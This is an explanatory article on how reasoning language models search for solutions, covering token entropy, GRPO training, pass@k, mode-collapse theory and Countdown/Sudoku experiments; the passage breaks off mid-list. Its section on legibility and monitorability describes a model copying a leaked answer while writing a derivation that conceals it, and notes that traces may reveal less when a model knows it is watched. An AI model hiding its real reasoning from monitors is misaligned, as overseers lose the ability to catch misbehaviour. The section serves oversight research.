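# How reasoning models explore solutions: guided search, diversity, and whether the search can be read

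## What it means for a reasoning model to search

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples. Researchers call the text before the answer the trace, or the chain of thought. The trace may lead straight to the answer on an easy question, but the first idea often fails on a hard one, and the trace then records the attempt, where the model dropped it, and what came next. Computer scientists call this kind of process search. It requires a set of possible partial solutions, a way to get from one to the next, and a test for whether the search is finished.

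How widely a model searches affects which problems it can solve. If people can read the search, overseers can see what the model considered and rejected, and may notice a plan that the final answer would not show.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A decoding rule picks one, the program running the model adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. If the rule always picks the most probable token, every run produces the same attempt. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, attempts differ, and one early difference can change the rest of the attempt. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) therefore treats the decoding rule as a search policy in its own right. This policy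 is short-sighted because it compares tokens by likelihood, regardless of whether the line of reasoning is making progress.

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The softmax function turns the model's raw token scores, z, into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. The first token is more likely at all three temperatures, but the model picks the second far more often at T = 2 than at T = 0.5.

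Entropy measures this spread. For one token position, it is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when a single token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the splits above have entropies of 0.22 at T = 0.5, 0.50 at T = 1 and 0.64 at T = 2.

Most positions in a reasoning trace have almost no entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy at more than a million positions in the reasoning model Qwen3-8B's work on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01, which is near-certainty, at just over half of the positions. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, about the uncertainty of a coin toss between two tokens. The low-entropy tokens were largely word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The high-entropy tokens included words like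 "wait", "however" and "suppose", which the researchers named "forking tokens" because the reasoning can go different ways from there. As a check, they changed the temperature at the forks and elsewhere separately, and found that lowering it at the forks hurt scores much more than lowering it everywhere else. That is decent evidence that the forks matter, though it comes from one small model on one kind of problem. A high-entropy position also need not be a real choice of method, since entropy is high even when the model is only choosing between "thus" and "so".

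### A small search problem

A well-known puzzle makes the vocabulary concrete. The task is to reach 24 from 2, 5, 8 and 11, using every number exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each step combines two numbers into one, so a full attempt takes three steps. There are 36 possible first steps (six pairs, six ways of combining each), then 18, then 6, which makes 3,888 complete sequences. A conventional program can run through all of them in an instant. A language model samples a handful that look promising, and its trace might go like this (the example is invented):

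> 11 + 8 + 5 = 24. But that leaves the 2 unused, and every number has to go in. Start again. Maybe a product: 11 − 8 = 3, 5 + 2 = 7, and 3 × 7 = 21. Too low. Wait, 24 is also 6 × 4. 11 − 5 = 6. That leaves 8 and 2, and 8 ÷ 2 = 4. So (11 − 5) × (8 ÷ 2) = 24, with each number used once.

The trace has three branches, or separate attempts at a solution. The first has correct arithmetic but is a dead end because it breaks the rule about using every number. The second follows the rule but misses the target. "Start again" marks backtracking, where the model leaves a branch and returns to an earlier point, in this case the original four numbers. The last sentence contains the test for whether the model has finished.

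When a model backtracks in writing, the failed attempt stays in the text and continues to influence the probability of every later token. A failed sum such as 11 + 8 + 5 may keep the model from trying the same sum again, but it may also keep the model thinking about sums.

### Three places where the search can happen

The search above took place inside one trace. Sharon describes chain-of-thought reasoning as linear, with the model committed to each step once it has written it. This is a fair description of an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, but it fits trained reasoning models less well because they write "wait" and go back, as the forking tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces illustrate.

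An outer program can also run the search by managing many rollouts, which are complete attempts sampled from the model. The simplest version samples a hundred attempts and checks each. In Tree of Thoughts, the family of methods that Sharon analyses, the program stores a tree of partial solutions and decides which to extend. It uses the model only to propose next steps and, usually, to grade positions. In the 24 puzzle, the program might hold the position reached after 11 − 5 = 6, with 2, 6 and 8 still to combine, and ask the model to rate the chance of reaching 24 from there as sure, maybe or impossible. It would then keep only the best few positions. If the model rates this one too low, the program discards it and cannot recover the solution it leads to.

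Backtracking in a search run by a program differs from backtracking within a single trace. When the program returns to an earlier node, it sends the model only the steps that lead to that node, so the failed branch no longer influences what comes next. The model samples its proposals, so it may suggest different steps on the second visit. The program's log also records exactly which branches it opened and closed, whereas a reader of a single trace has to infer this from the prose.

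Finally, a model may weigh alternatives without writing any of them down, using only its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. Researchers call this latent reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why it has limits in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Information within a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. A three-step puzzle may be short enough for the model to solve without writing out the steps.

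### Training on checked answers

Developers produce much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. The model receives a problem x and writes an output y. An automatic verifier returns a reward r = 1 if the final answer is correct and r = 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to maximize the average reward. The verifier typically compares the answer with a known one for mathematics and runs tests for code. In the 24 puzzle, checking only the final number would be useless because the problem already states it. The verifier would have to evaluate the expression and count the numbers used.

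Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of turning these rewards into training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

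Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the two correct rollouts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from the recorded solve rates of some 215,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples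 others.

The division by the standard deviation is the contested part of the formula. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division favours problems where the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, since a small standard deviation makes for large advantages. A lone success among eight has an advantage of +2.65, against +1 for each success in an even split. Even so, near-unanimous problems don't dominate the training. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one problem is the standard deviation multiplied by a term for the contrast between right and wrong rollouts. With that contrast held equal, the lone success produces an update of size 0.33 and the even split one of 0.50. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the sizes would be 0.11 and 0.25, so dividing narrows the gap between hard problems and those of medium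 difficulty without reversing it.

For the study of search, it matters more that the reward distinguishes so little. *DeepSeekMath* describes a basic version of GRPO in which every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the verifier accepts the trace above, training reinforces the useless 11 + 8 + 5 = 24 along with the line that solved the puzzle. The formula also has no term for whether two correct rollouts took the same route. The paper also tries a version that rewards each step separately, which requires a model that can grade steps.

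### Counting what a model can solve

Average accuracy measures how often a model succeeds, but not how many different problems it can solve. Researchers measure that with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@k gives coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Running exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, proposed a better estimate. Sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

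pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only wrong ones, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The result is then averaged over the problems.

Suppose two models each make 16 attempts at each of two problems. Model A solves the first problem in all 16 attempts and never solves the second. Model B solves the first problem in 8 attempts and the second in 2.

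| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

A is the better choice when you get only one answer. With eight tries and a way to recognise a correct answer, B is far better, because it sometimes solves the second problem and A never did. At k = 8, B's score on the second problem is 1 − C(14, 8) ÷ C(16, 8) = 1 − 3,003 ÷ 12,870, or 0.77. Yue and colleagues report a similar pattern in real models, where base models (models before reinforcement learning) overtake their trained versions at large k.

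*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the estimate: the n attempts must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. With only 16 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail every one about 44% of the time, so A's zero on the second problem is weak evidence that A cannot solve it.

A high pass@k is also a poor guide to what a user would get, because somebody still has to find the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues' Codex-S model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers had no tests to consult and picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, that sample was correct for 44.5%. Yue and colleagues accept this drawback because they use pass@k to find the upper limit of what a model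 can do.

Lucky guesses are a problem in mathematics because a faulty trace can end in the right number, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found at least one sound trace for 24 of the 25 questions that the base model answered correctly in under 5% of its attempts. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

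Coverage depends partly on the sampling temperature. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A single attempt should stay close to the model's best guess, but among a hundred attempts, a few unusual ones do little harm, and one of them may be the only success.

### What counts as a different attempt

Extra attempts help only if they differ in some useful way, and "diversity" covers several kinds of difference. The 24 puzzle illustrates four of them.

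Attempts may differ only in wording, as with "take 5 from 11" and "11 minus 5". They may also use different equations to carry out the same plan. For example, (11 − 5) × (8 ÷ 2) has 4 as an intermediate result, while ((11 − 5) × 8) ÷ 2 has 48. Attempts differ more deeply when they use different strategies, such as looking for two factors of 24 or adding up the large numbers and then trying to fit in what remains. They can also differ in their final answer, which might be 24, 21 or that the puzzle is impossible.

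A model can reach a new answer without trying a new strategy. If it follows the factor strategy but computes 11 − 5 as 5, it gets 20, which is a new answer from the right strategy. Two models can therefore give equally varied answers when one has tried several methods and the other has made several mistakes.

The usual measures of diversity detect different kinds of it. Token entropy rises with any uncertainty about the next token, even if only the phrasing is uncertain. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among many attempts, depends only on those answers. Comparing texts is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by their textual overlap with a reference solution, and programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than equivalent ones. Even the tree-search programs have trouble recognising duplicates. Computing 11 − 5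 and then 8 ÷ 2 leaves the same two numbers as computing them in the opposite order, but a program that stores each sequence of steps as text will treat the two orders as separate branches. This case is easy to fix, but Sharon lists reliable detection of such duplicates in free-text reasoning as an open problem.

Asking a model for variety does not reliably produce it. According to Sharon, when a program asks a model to list five different next steps in a single response, the five are often more similar in meaning than five steps sampled independently.

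### Whether anyone can read the search

Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability are three properties of a trace that are easy to run together.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace. The invented trace above is legible, but a model might reach the same expression through private abbreviations and scraps of several languages. A human reader couldn't follow that trace, even though every scrap contributed to the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues allow for this possibility. Their argument about transformers establishes that long reasoning must pass through the text, but not that people can decode it. They expect current models to be readable by default because those models learned to use words from human writing.

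Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what determined the answer. Suppose a stray comment in the prompt for the 24 puzzle contains the solution. The model copies it, then writes a derivation that starts from 24 = 6 × 4 and never mentions the comment. The trace is fully legible, but it is unfaithful because the answer came from the comment and not the derivation.

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour, chiefly from its trace. For example, the property might be that the model used a leaked solution. If the words "the comment already gives the expression" appear in ten pages of muddled arithmetic, a monitor can flag the case, even if the other pages poorly reflect the model's computation. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that a trace can be an incomplete account of the reasoning and still be useful for catching misbehaviour.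 The same ten pages might be no help in detecting another property, so a claim that a model is "monitorable" is incomplete unless it specifies the property.

Korbak and colleagues suggest a different test for each property: having another language model grade traces for clarity, altering a trace to see whether the answer changes, and measuring how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in a staged task. They also distinguish two reasons why a monitor might succeed. If a task is hard enough, the model needs the trace as working memory, so some of the relevant reasoning has to appear there. Copying a leaked answer doesn't require working memory, so a monitor can catch it only if the model tends to write out its reasoning anyway. That tendency could weaken if training penalises long traces or if the model knows that someone is reading them.

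## Why training for reward narrows the search, in theory

An automatic verifier gives the same reward to every correct attempt, whichever route the model took, so the reward does not favour keeping several routes open. Researchers working from theory have predicted different kinds of narrowing as a result, though the best-known result on its own implies hardly any.

### The best possible policy under a KL penalty

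Reinforcement learning researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over attempts, the policy, written π. Many training methods reward the policy for correct answers and penalise it for moving away from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]

summed over all possible attempts y. It is zero when the two policies agree, and large when π favours attempts that the reference makes very unlikely. The objective is then

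J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact solution. The reward R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) ÷ (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not sum to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, G, and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖G)

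Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is G itself:

G(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) ÷ Z

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls this result well known and traces it to work from 2010 onwards.

Suppose a model has two correct strategies for a problem. It uses one in 9% of attempts and the other in 1%, and the remaining 90% of attempts are wrong. Correct attempts earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.2. Each correct strategy's probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.2), about 148, and then divided by Z.

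| | Before training | Weight | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct strategy | 0.09 | 13.36 | 0.85 |
| Rare correct strategy | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.09 |
| Wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Accuracy rises from 10% to 94%, but the ratio between the correct strategies stays at 9:1. Changing β affects the accuracy but not the ratio. At β = 1 the three probabilities are 0.21, 0.02 and 0.77, and at β = 0.1 they are 0.90, 0.10 and almost zero.

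The rare strategy is now about nine times as likely as before, so someone sampling from this ideal model would find it sooner than with the base model. The formula therefore predicts that training preserves an existing imbalance, which is weaker than the claim that training destroys variety.

### The argument that collapse is built in

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's output on one of several good answers. Dividing the formula for one attempt by the formula for another removes Z:

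log [G(y₁) ÷ G(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) ÷ π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) ÷ β

If both attempts earn the same reward, as correct answers do under RLVR, the last term is zero and the reference policy alone sets the ratio, so lowering β does not help the rarer answer. If the rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference. For example, if two attempts are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, the better attempt ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

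The argument holds only if training reaches the global optimum and the model is flexible enough to represent it. When rewards are equal, the reference policy must also be very lopsided already, because training would leave an even split unchanged. When rewards are unequal, β must be small compared with the gaps between them. GX-Chen and colleagues also use a demanding standard for variety, which requires every high-reward attempt to have a high probability. "Designed to mode collapse" fairly describes the unequal-reward case, but it is too strong for ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, where the objective only fails to correct an imbalance already present in the base model.

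*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite. An exponential is never zero, so every option the reference policy could produce keeps some probability, and the paper concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Both proofs are valid, but they differ on whether a strategy with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as having survived. A search with a few hundred rollouts will almost never sample such a strategy, so GX-Chen and colleagues' standard is more useful here.

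Changing the penalty from the reverse KL used above to the forward KL, where π and π_ref swap places, keeps the 9:1 ratio in the example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and the forward KL as "mode-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting a restricted shape, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either penalty. They also derive the best policy under the forward KL, which is β π_ref(y) ÷ (Λ − R(y)), with Λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this gives 0.74, 0.08 and 0.18, and the ratio of the first two is again 9:1.

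Changing the reward does work. The ratio formula implies that the rare strategy would become as likely as the common one if its reward were 0.44 higher (β × log 9). GX-Chen and colleagues build a training method on this idea.

In toy experiments on a single distribution over 100 tokens, their results followed the formula. Their simplest language-model experiment supports the worry about collapse better than it supports the formula. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula can explain a near-total preference for 1 only if the base model's preference was already that strong, and it cannot explain any run that settled on 2. Something in the training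 process must have added to the imbalance.

### The route matters when there is no penalty

Many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. For example, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, set its coefficient, β, to zero by default. Without the penalty, every mixture of correct strategies earns the maximum reward and is equally good under the objective, whether the split is 50:50, 9:1 or 100:0. The final split therefore depends on how training proceeds.

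Cui and colleagues derive that route for a simplified policy in which each option has its own adjustable score, which softmax then converts to a probability. One step of the basic policy gradient method changes an option's score by

learning rate × probability of the option × its advantage

In the example, the average reward is 0.1, so both correct strategies have an advantage of 0.9 (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes only the speed here). The common strategy's score rises by 0.081 times the learning rate, and the rare one's by 0.009 times the learning rate. The common strategy gains nine times as much because each update is multiplied by the strategy's probability, and the model already used the common strategy nine times as often.

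Repeating this in very small steps until accuracy reaches 94%, the same as under the KL optimum, widens the ratio from 9:1 to about 98:1. The common strategy then has a probability of 0.93, and the rare one is just under 0.01, slightly below where it started. These figures are only rough, because the calculation treats all the wrong answers as one option and ignores sampling noise. But it does show that two training methods can reach the same accuracy while giving the rare strategy very different probabilities.

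A different algorithm, the natural policy gradient, changes each score in proportion to the advantage alone and would keep the ratio at 9:1. Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use it on language models because it takes too long to compute. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as a way to counter that pressure that needs careful tuning.

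### What a handful of rollouts can miss

The calculations so far assume that training sees every possible attempt in its correct proportion. A real training step sees a small group of rollouts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, use a simple inequality, the union bound, to show what this costs. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If a region of the solution space has probability p, then

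chance that G rollouts reach the region at least once ≤ G × p

Ten rollouts therefore reach a region of probability 0.001 in at most 1% of groups. When the rollouts are independent, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − p)^G, or 0.996% here, so the bound is close. It is much looser for common strategies. In the example, the bound for the common strategy is 90%, but the exact chance is 61%. The rare strategy appears in just under 10% of groups.

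Now suppose the 0.001 region contains the only correct solutions to a problem. In the other 99% of groups, every rollout fails, so every reward equals the mean, every GRPO advantage is zero, and the rewards don't change the model. A KL penalty, if there is one, would only pull the model back towards the reference policy.

A successful group provides a strong training signal by comparison, since a lone success in ten attempts has an advantage of +3. But even 100 groups on the same problem give only a 63% chance of at least one success. That figure assumes the model's probabilities stay the same in the meantime, which they may not, because training on other problems keeps changing them.

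Zero advantages also work against rare strategies on problems that the model solves almost every time. At 94% accuracy, more than half of all groups of ten rollouts are entirely correct, and a rare strategy that appears in one of those groups is not reinforced. The effects of chance can therefore become permanent. If only the common strategy succeeds in a few early groups, training shifts the model towards it, and once nearly every rollout is correct, there is little signal to shift it back. This could also explain the runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment that settled on the number the base model was less likely to produce, although they did not test that explanation.

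Some decoding rules, such as top-p sampling, make the problem worse. Top-p samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Yang and colleagues point out that this can exclude a token a strategy needs, giving the strategy a probability of exactly zero in the current round of rollouts. Updates from other rollouts may later make that token likely enough to sample, but until then no rollout can reach the strategy. Yang and colleagues propose steering some rollouts towards less likely openings.

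### Entropy and the performance ceiling

To study narrowing, Cui and colleagues measured the average entropy per token while training 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Entropy fell steeply at first and then slowly towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose steeply and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 accounted for an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance.

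They found that one curve described the relation in all their runs:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and dataset. In an invented example with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 0.16 when H = 1, 0.37 when H = 0.5, and 0.50 when H = 0. The first half-unit drop in entropy raises accuracy by 21 points, and the second raises it by 13. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the curve has a ceiling at b − a.

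Cui and colleagues fitted this relation to data rather than deriving it from the training algorithm. Their forecasting test is better evidence for it than a good fit, because any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will lie near some smooth curve. They fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, then predicted the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The constants were also about the same under three training algorithms.

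Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that losing entropy causes the ceiling. When Cui and colleagues used an ordinary KL penalty to hold entropy steady, performance got worse. Preserving entropy is therefore not enough by itself, although more selective ways of preserving it did help. Cui and colleagues also say that the relation may not be universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or with training data from outside the model's own rollouts.

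*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) has since derived an approximate relation of the same form. The derivation requires the fully trained model to earn a perfect average reward and the learning rate to follow a particular schedule. It also uses entropy over whole responses, whereas Cui and colleagues average entropy over tokens. Their Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 38.6% across seven mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training, so the derivation at best explains an idealised version of what they measured.

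What Cui and colleagues did derive is a rule for when entropy falls. For the same simplified policy, and to a first approximation,

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log probability, change in score)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls if training raises the scores of options that were already likely, and rises if it raises the scores of unlikely ones.

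Suppose a position has two options, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the likely option is correct, its advantage is 0.2 and the other's is −0.8. Under the natural policy gradient, where scores change in proportion to advantage, the covariance is +0.22 times the learning rate, and entropy falls by about that much. If the unlikely option is correct, the covariance has the same size but the opposite sign, and entropy rises. By this rule, entropy falls when a model is usually right where it is confident, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce it. Whether a given model meets that condition is an empirical question.

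Cui and colleagues checked this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve resembled that of the falling entropy. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was better justified. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports generally weak correlations between the covariance terms and the change in entropy. It suggests this is because the derivation assumes stochastic gradient descent, the simplest way of updating a model, while actual training uses a different optimiser. The covariance rule probably explains the overall direction of the change in entropy but is a poor way to predict individual steps.

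Token entropy can also be a misleading measure of the search itself. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some trained models, average token entropy had risen while the entropy of final answers had fallen. The choice of each next token had become less predictable on average, but the final answers varied less across attempts.

### Low probability is not zero probability

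Reinforcement learning can make a solution easy to find when the base model would practically never have reached it, even though the solution was never strictly impossible. Wu and colleagues note that softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response has one too, unless the decoding rule excludes it. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model could do.

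Gains of this kind would even be large at the KL optimum. A lone correct strategy with probability 0.001 would rise to 0.13 at β = 0.2 and to 0.96 at β = 0.1. If training fails to find such a strategy, the likely causes are the limited number of rollouts and the path that training takes. These are easier to fix than a limit built into the objective, because a developer can sample more or sample differently. Wu and colleagues found some questions that only the trained models solved, although the trained models lost more questions than they gained.

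The simplified policy in these derivations also leaves out parameter sharing. It gives each option its own score, so updating one score affects the other options only because the probabilities must sum to one. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem and strategy. Training on easy problems might therefore make a useful strategy more likely on a hard one, even if no rollout on the hard problem ever succeeded. The formulas above can't represent this effect, which is the main reason to be cautious about the more pessimistic predictions.

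Sharing parameters can also do harm. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, proves that a training step can make every sampled attempt less likely, including the correct ones. This happens when all the attempts would push the parameters in similar directions and the failed attempts push harder. A correct attempt's score always goes up in the simplified policy, but in a real network it can go down along with the scores of failed attempts that closely resemble it.

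## Experiments on puzzles whose full search tree is known

In a small puzzle, a researcher can list every legal move from every position, which gives the complete search tree from the starting position to the solutions and dead ends. A program can then grade the search as well as the answer by checking whether each step was legal, whether the model had already visited that position, and which parts of the tree it never reached. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary mathematics problem, so a reader can see which branches a model tried but not which ones it missed.

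Puzzles also let researchers generate the training data themselves, so they know exactly what kind of search a model has learned from.

### Learning to search from written logs

Months before OpenAI released o1, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a small language model to search in text. They used Countdown, a general version of the 24 puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target between 10 and 100. They trained the model on 500,000 search logs from conventional programs. Some programs searched depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying another, and others searched breadth-first, comparing the positions at one level before going deeper. All of them used a heuristic to estimate how promising a position was, such as the gap between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. The programs solved only 57% of the puzzles,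 and the researchers kept the failed searches in the training data.

A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these logs, solved 51% of new puzzles. An identical model trained only on optimal solutions solved 26%, even though its data had 500,000 solved puzzles and the logs had only 285,000. This suggests that training on mistakes and recoveries helps, but some of the gap may come from extra computation, because the log-trained model could try one branch after another for up to 4,096 tokens while the other model wrote a single short solution.

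Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own successful searches, or with reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose by five or six percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of puzzles that the programs had failed to solve when they produced the logs. A different program from the same collection could have solved many of those puzzles, so solving them did not necessarily require a new strategy. The models solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the programs could solve. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), inserted steps from the optimal solution into the model's own failed searches and trained on the result.

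The logs record each position, operation and move to another branch, so a reader can see which branches the model dropped. Even here, though, they omit the heuristic scores and the reasons for pruning.

### One long search or many short attempts

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with equal computation by training two kinds of model from scratch on Countdown and on Sudoku. The backtracking model learned from the full logs of a depth-first search program, including its wrong turns, while the direct-solution model learned from only the correct paths in those logs. The main models were tiny, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

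At test time, the backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct-solution model made many short attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct, as in pass@k. Qin and colleagues compared the models at equal numbers of arithmetic operations instead of tokens, because each new token in a transformer draws on all the earlier ones, so computation grows faster than the length of the text. By their formula, one 4,096-token search takes the Countdown model about as many operations as 23 separate 256-token attempts, although it is only as long as 16 of them.

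The direct-solution model won on Countdown at every budget, and the backtracking model won on Sudoku.

Part of the explanation for Countdown is that the backtracking model learned to repeat the mistakes of the depth-first program it was trained to imitate. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong endpoints each model reached before finding a solution. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program. The direct-solution model, which was not trained on searches, solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts, including many that took the program far longer. The program's success rate also limited the backtracking model's. The program solved 57% of puzzles, and the backtracking model solved 102 of 200 test puzzles at its full budget. Larger backtracking models, up to 144 million parameters, did no better, while larger direct-solution models did improve.

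Training the backtracking model on a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies brought it close to the ceiling set by the new logs, but it still didn't beat the direct-solution model.

The training logs were also too wordy. Qin and colleagues guessed that the model could work out the last step of a search path internally, so they cut that step from the logs. The new model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, roughly matching the direct-solution model. They say it solved a superset of the puzzles the original model solved, but by their own figures it solved 41 new ones and failed 19 that the original had solved. Cutting the step also made the search less readable, because the model had to do part of the work without writing it down.

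Qin and colleagues attribute backtracking's advantage on Sudoku to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku leaves 50 to 60 cells to fill. If a model got each cell right 90% of the time, it would fill 50 cells without an error in 0.5% of attempts. A model that backtracks can undo a bad guess and keep the rest of its work.

To test this, they stacked two Countdown puzzles so the solver had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. The direct-solution model's lead shrank, and at some budgets disappeared. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million was unclear.

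The Sudoku test is weaker evidence because the researchers used the direct-solution model to fill in the extra cells, so the new boards may have suited it. The original comparison between the games is also flawed because the Sudoku model learned from a much better program, which combined depth-first search with seven standard human techniques and solved about 98% of its boards. This difference cannot easily explain the stacked Countdown result, since those logs came from the same kind of program as before. Depth probably matters, but the experiments don't isolate how much it matters.

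Reinforcement learning had different effects on the two Countdown models. Both were trained with GRPO on the puzzles they had already trained on. Afterward, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of test puzzles at its full budget, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and its pattern of mistakes no longer resembled the program's. The direct-solution model solved about 42% in a single attempt, but before GRPO it could already solve all of those puzzles within 64 attempts. Its attempts also became so similar that sampling more of them no longer helped much, as the theory of diversity collapse would predict.

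The experiment doesn't test whether backtracking protects a model against collapse, though the result may suggest that it does. Qin and colleagues gave the backtracking model one long attempt per puzzle, so the model could have become better at searching within a trace while its separate traces became more alike.

### Criteria for a systematic search

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, propose three conditions for a systematic search:

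- Validity: every step follows the rules of the puzzle.
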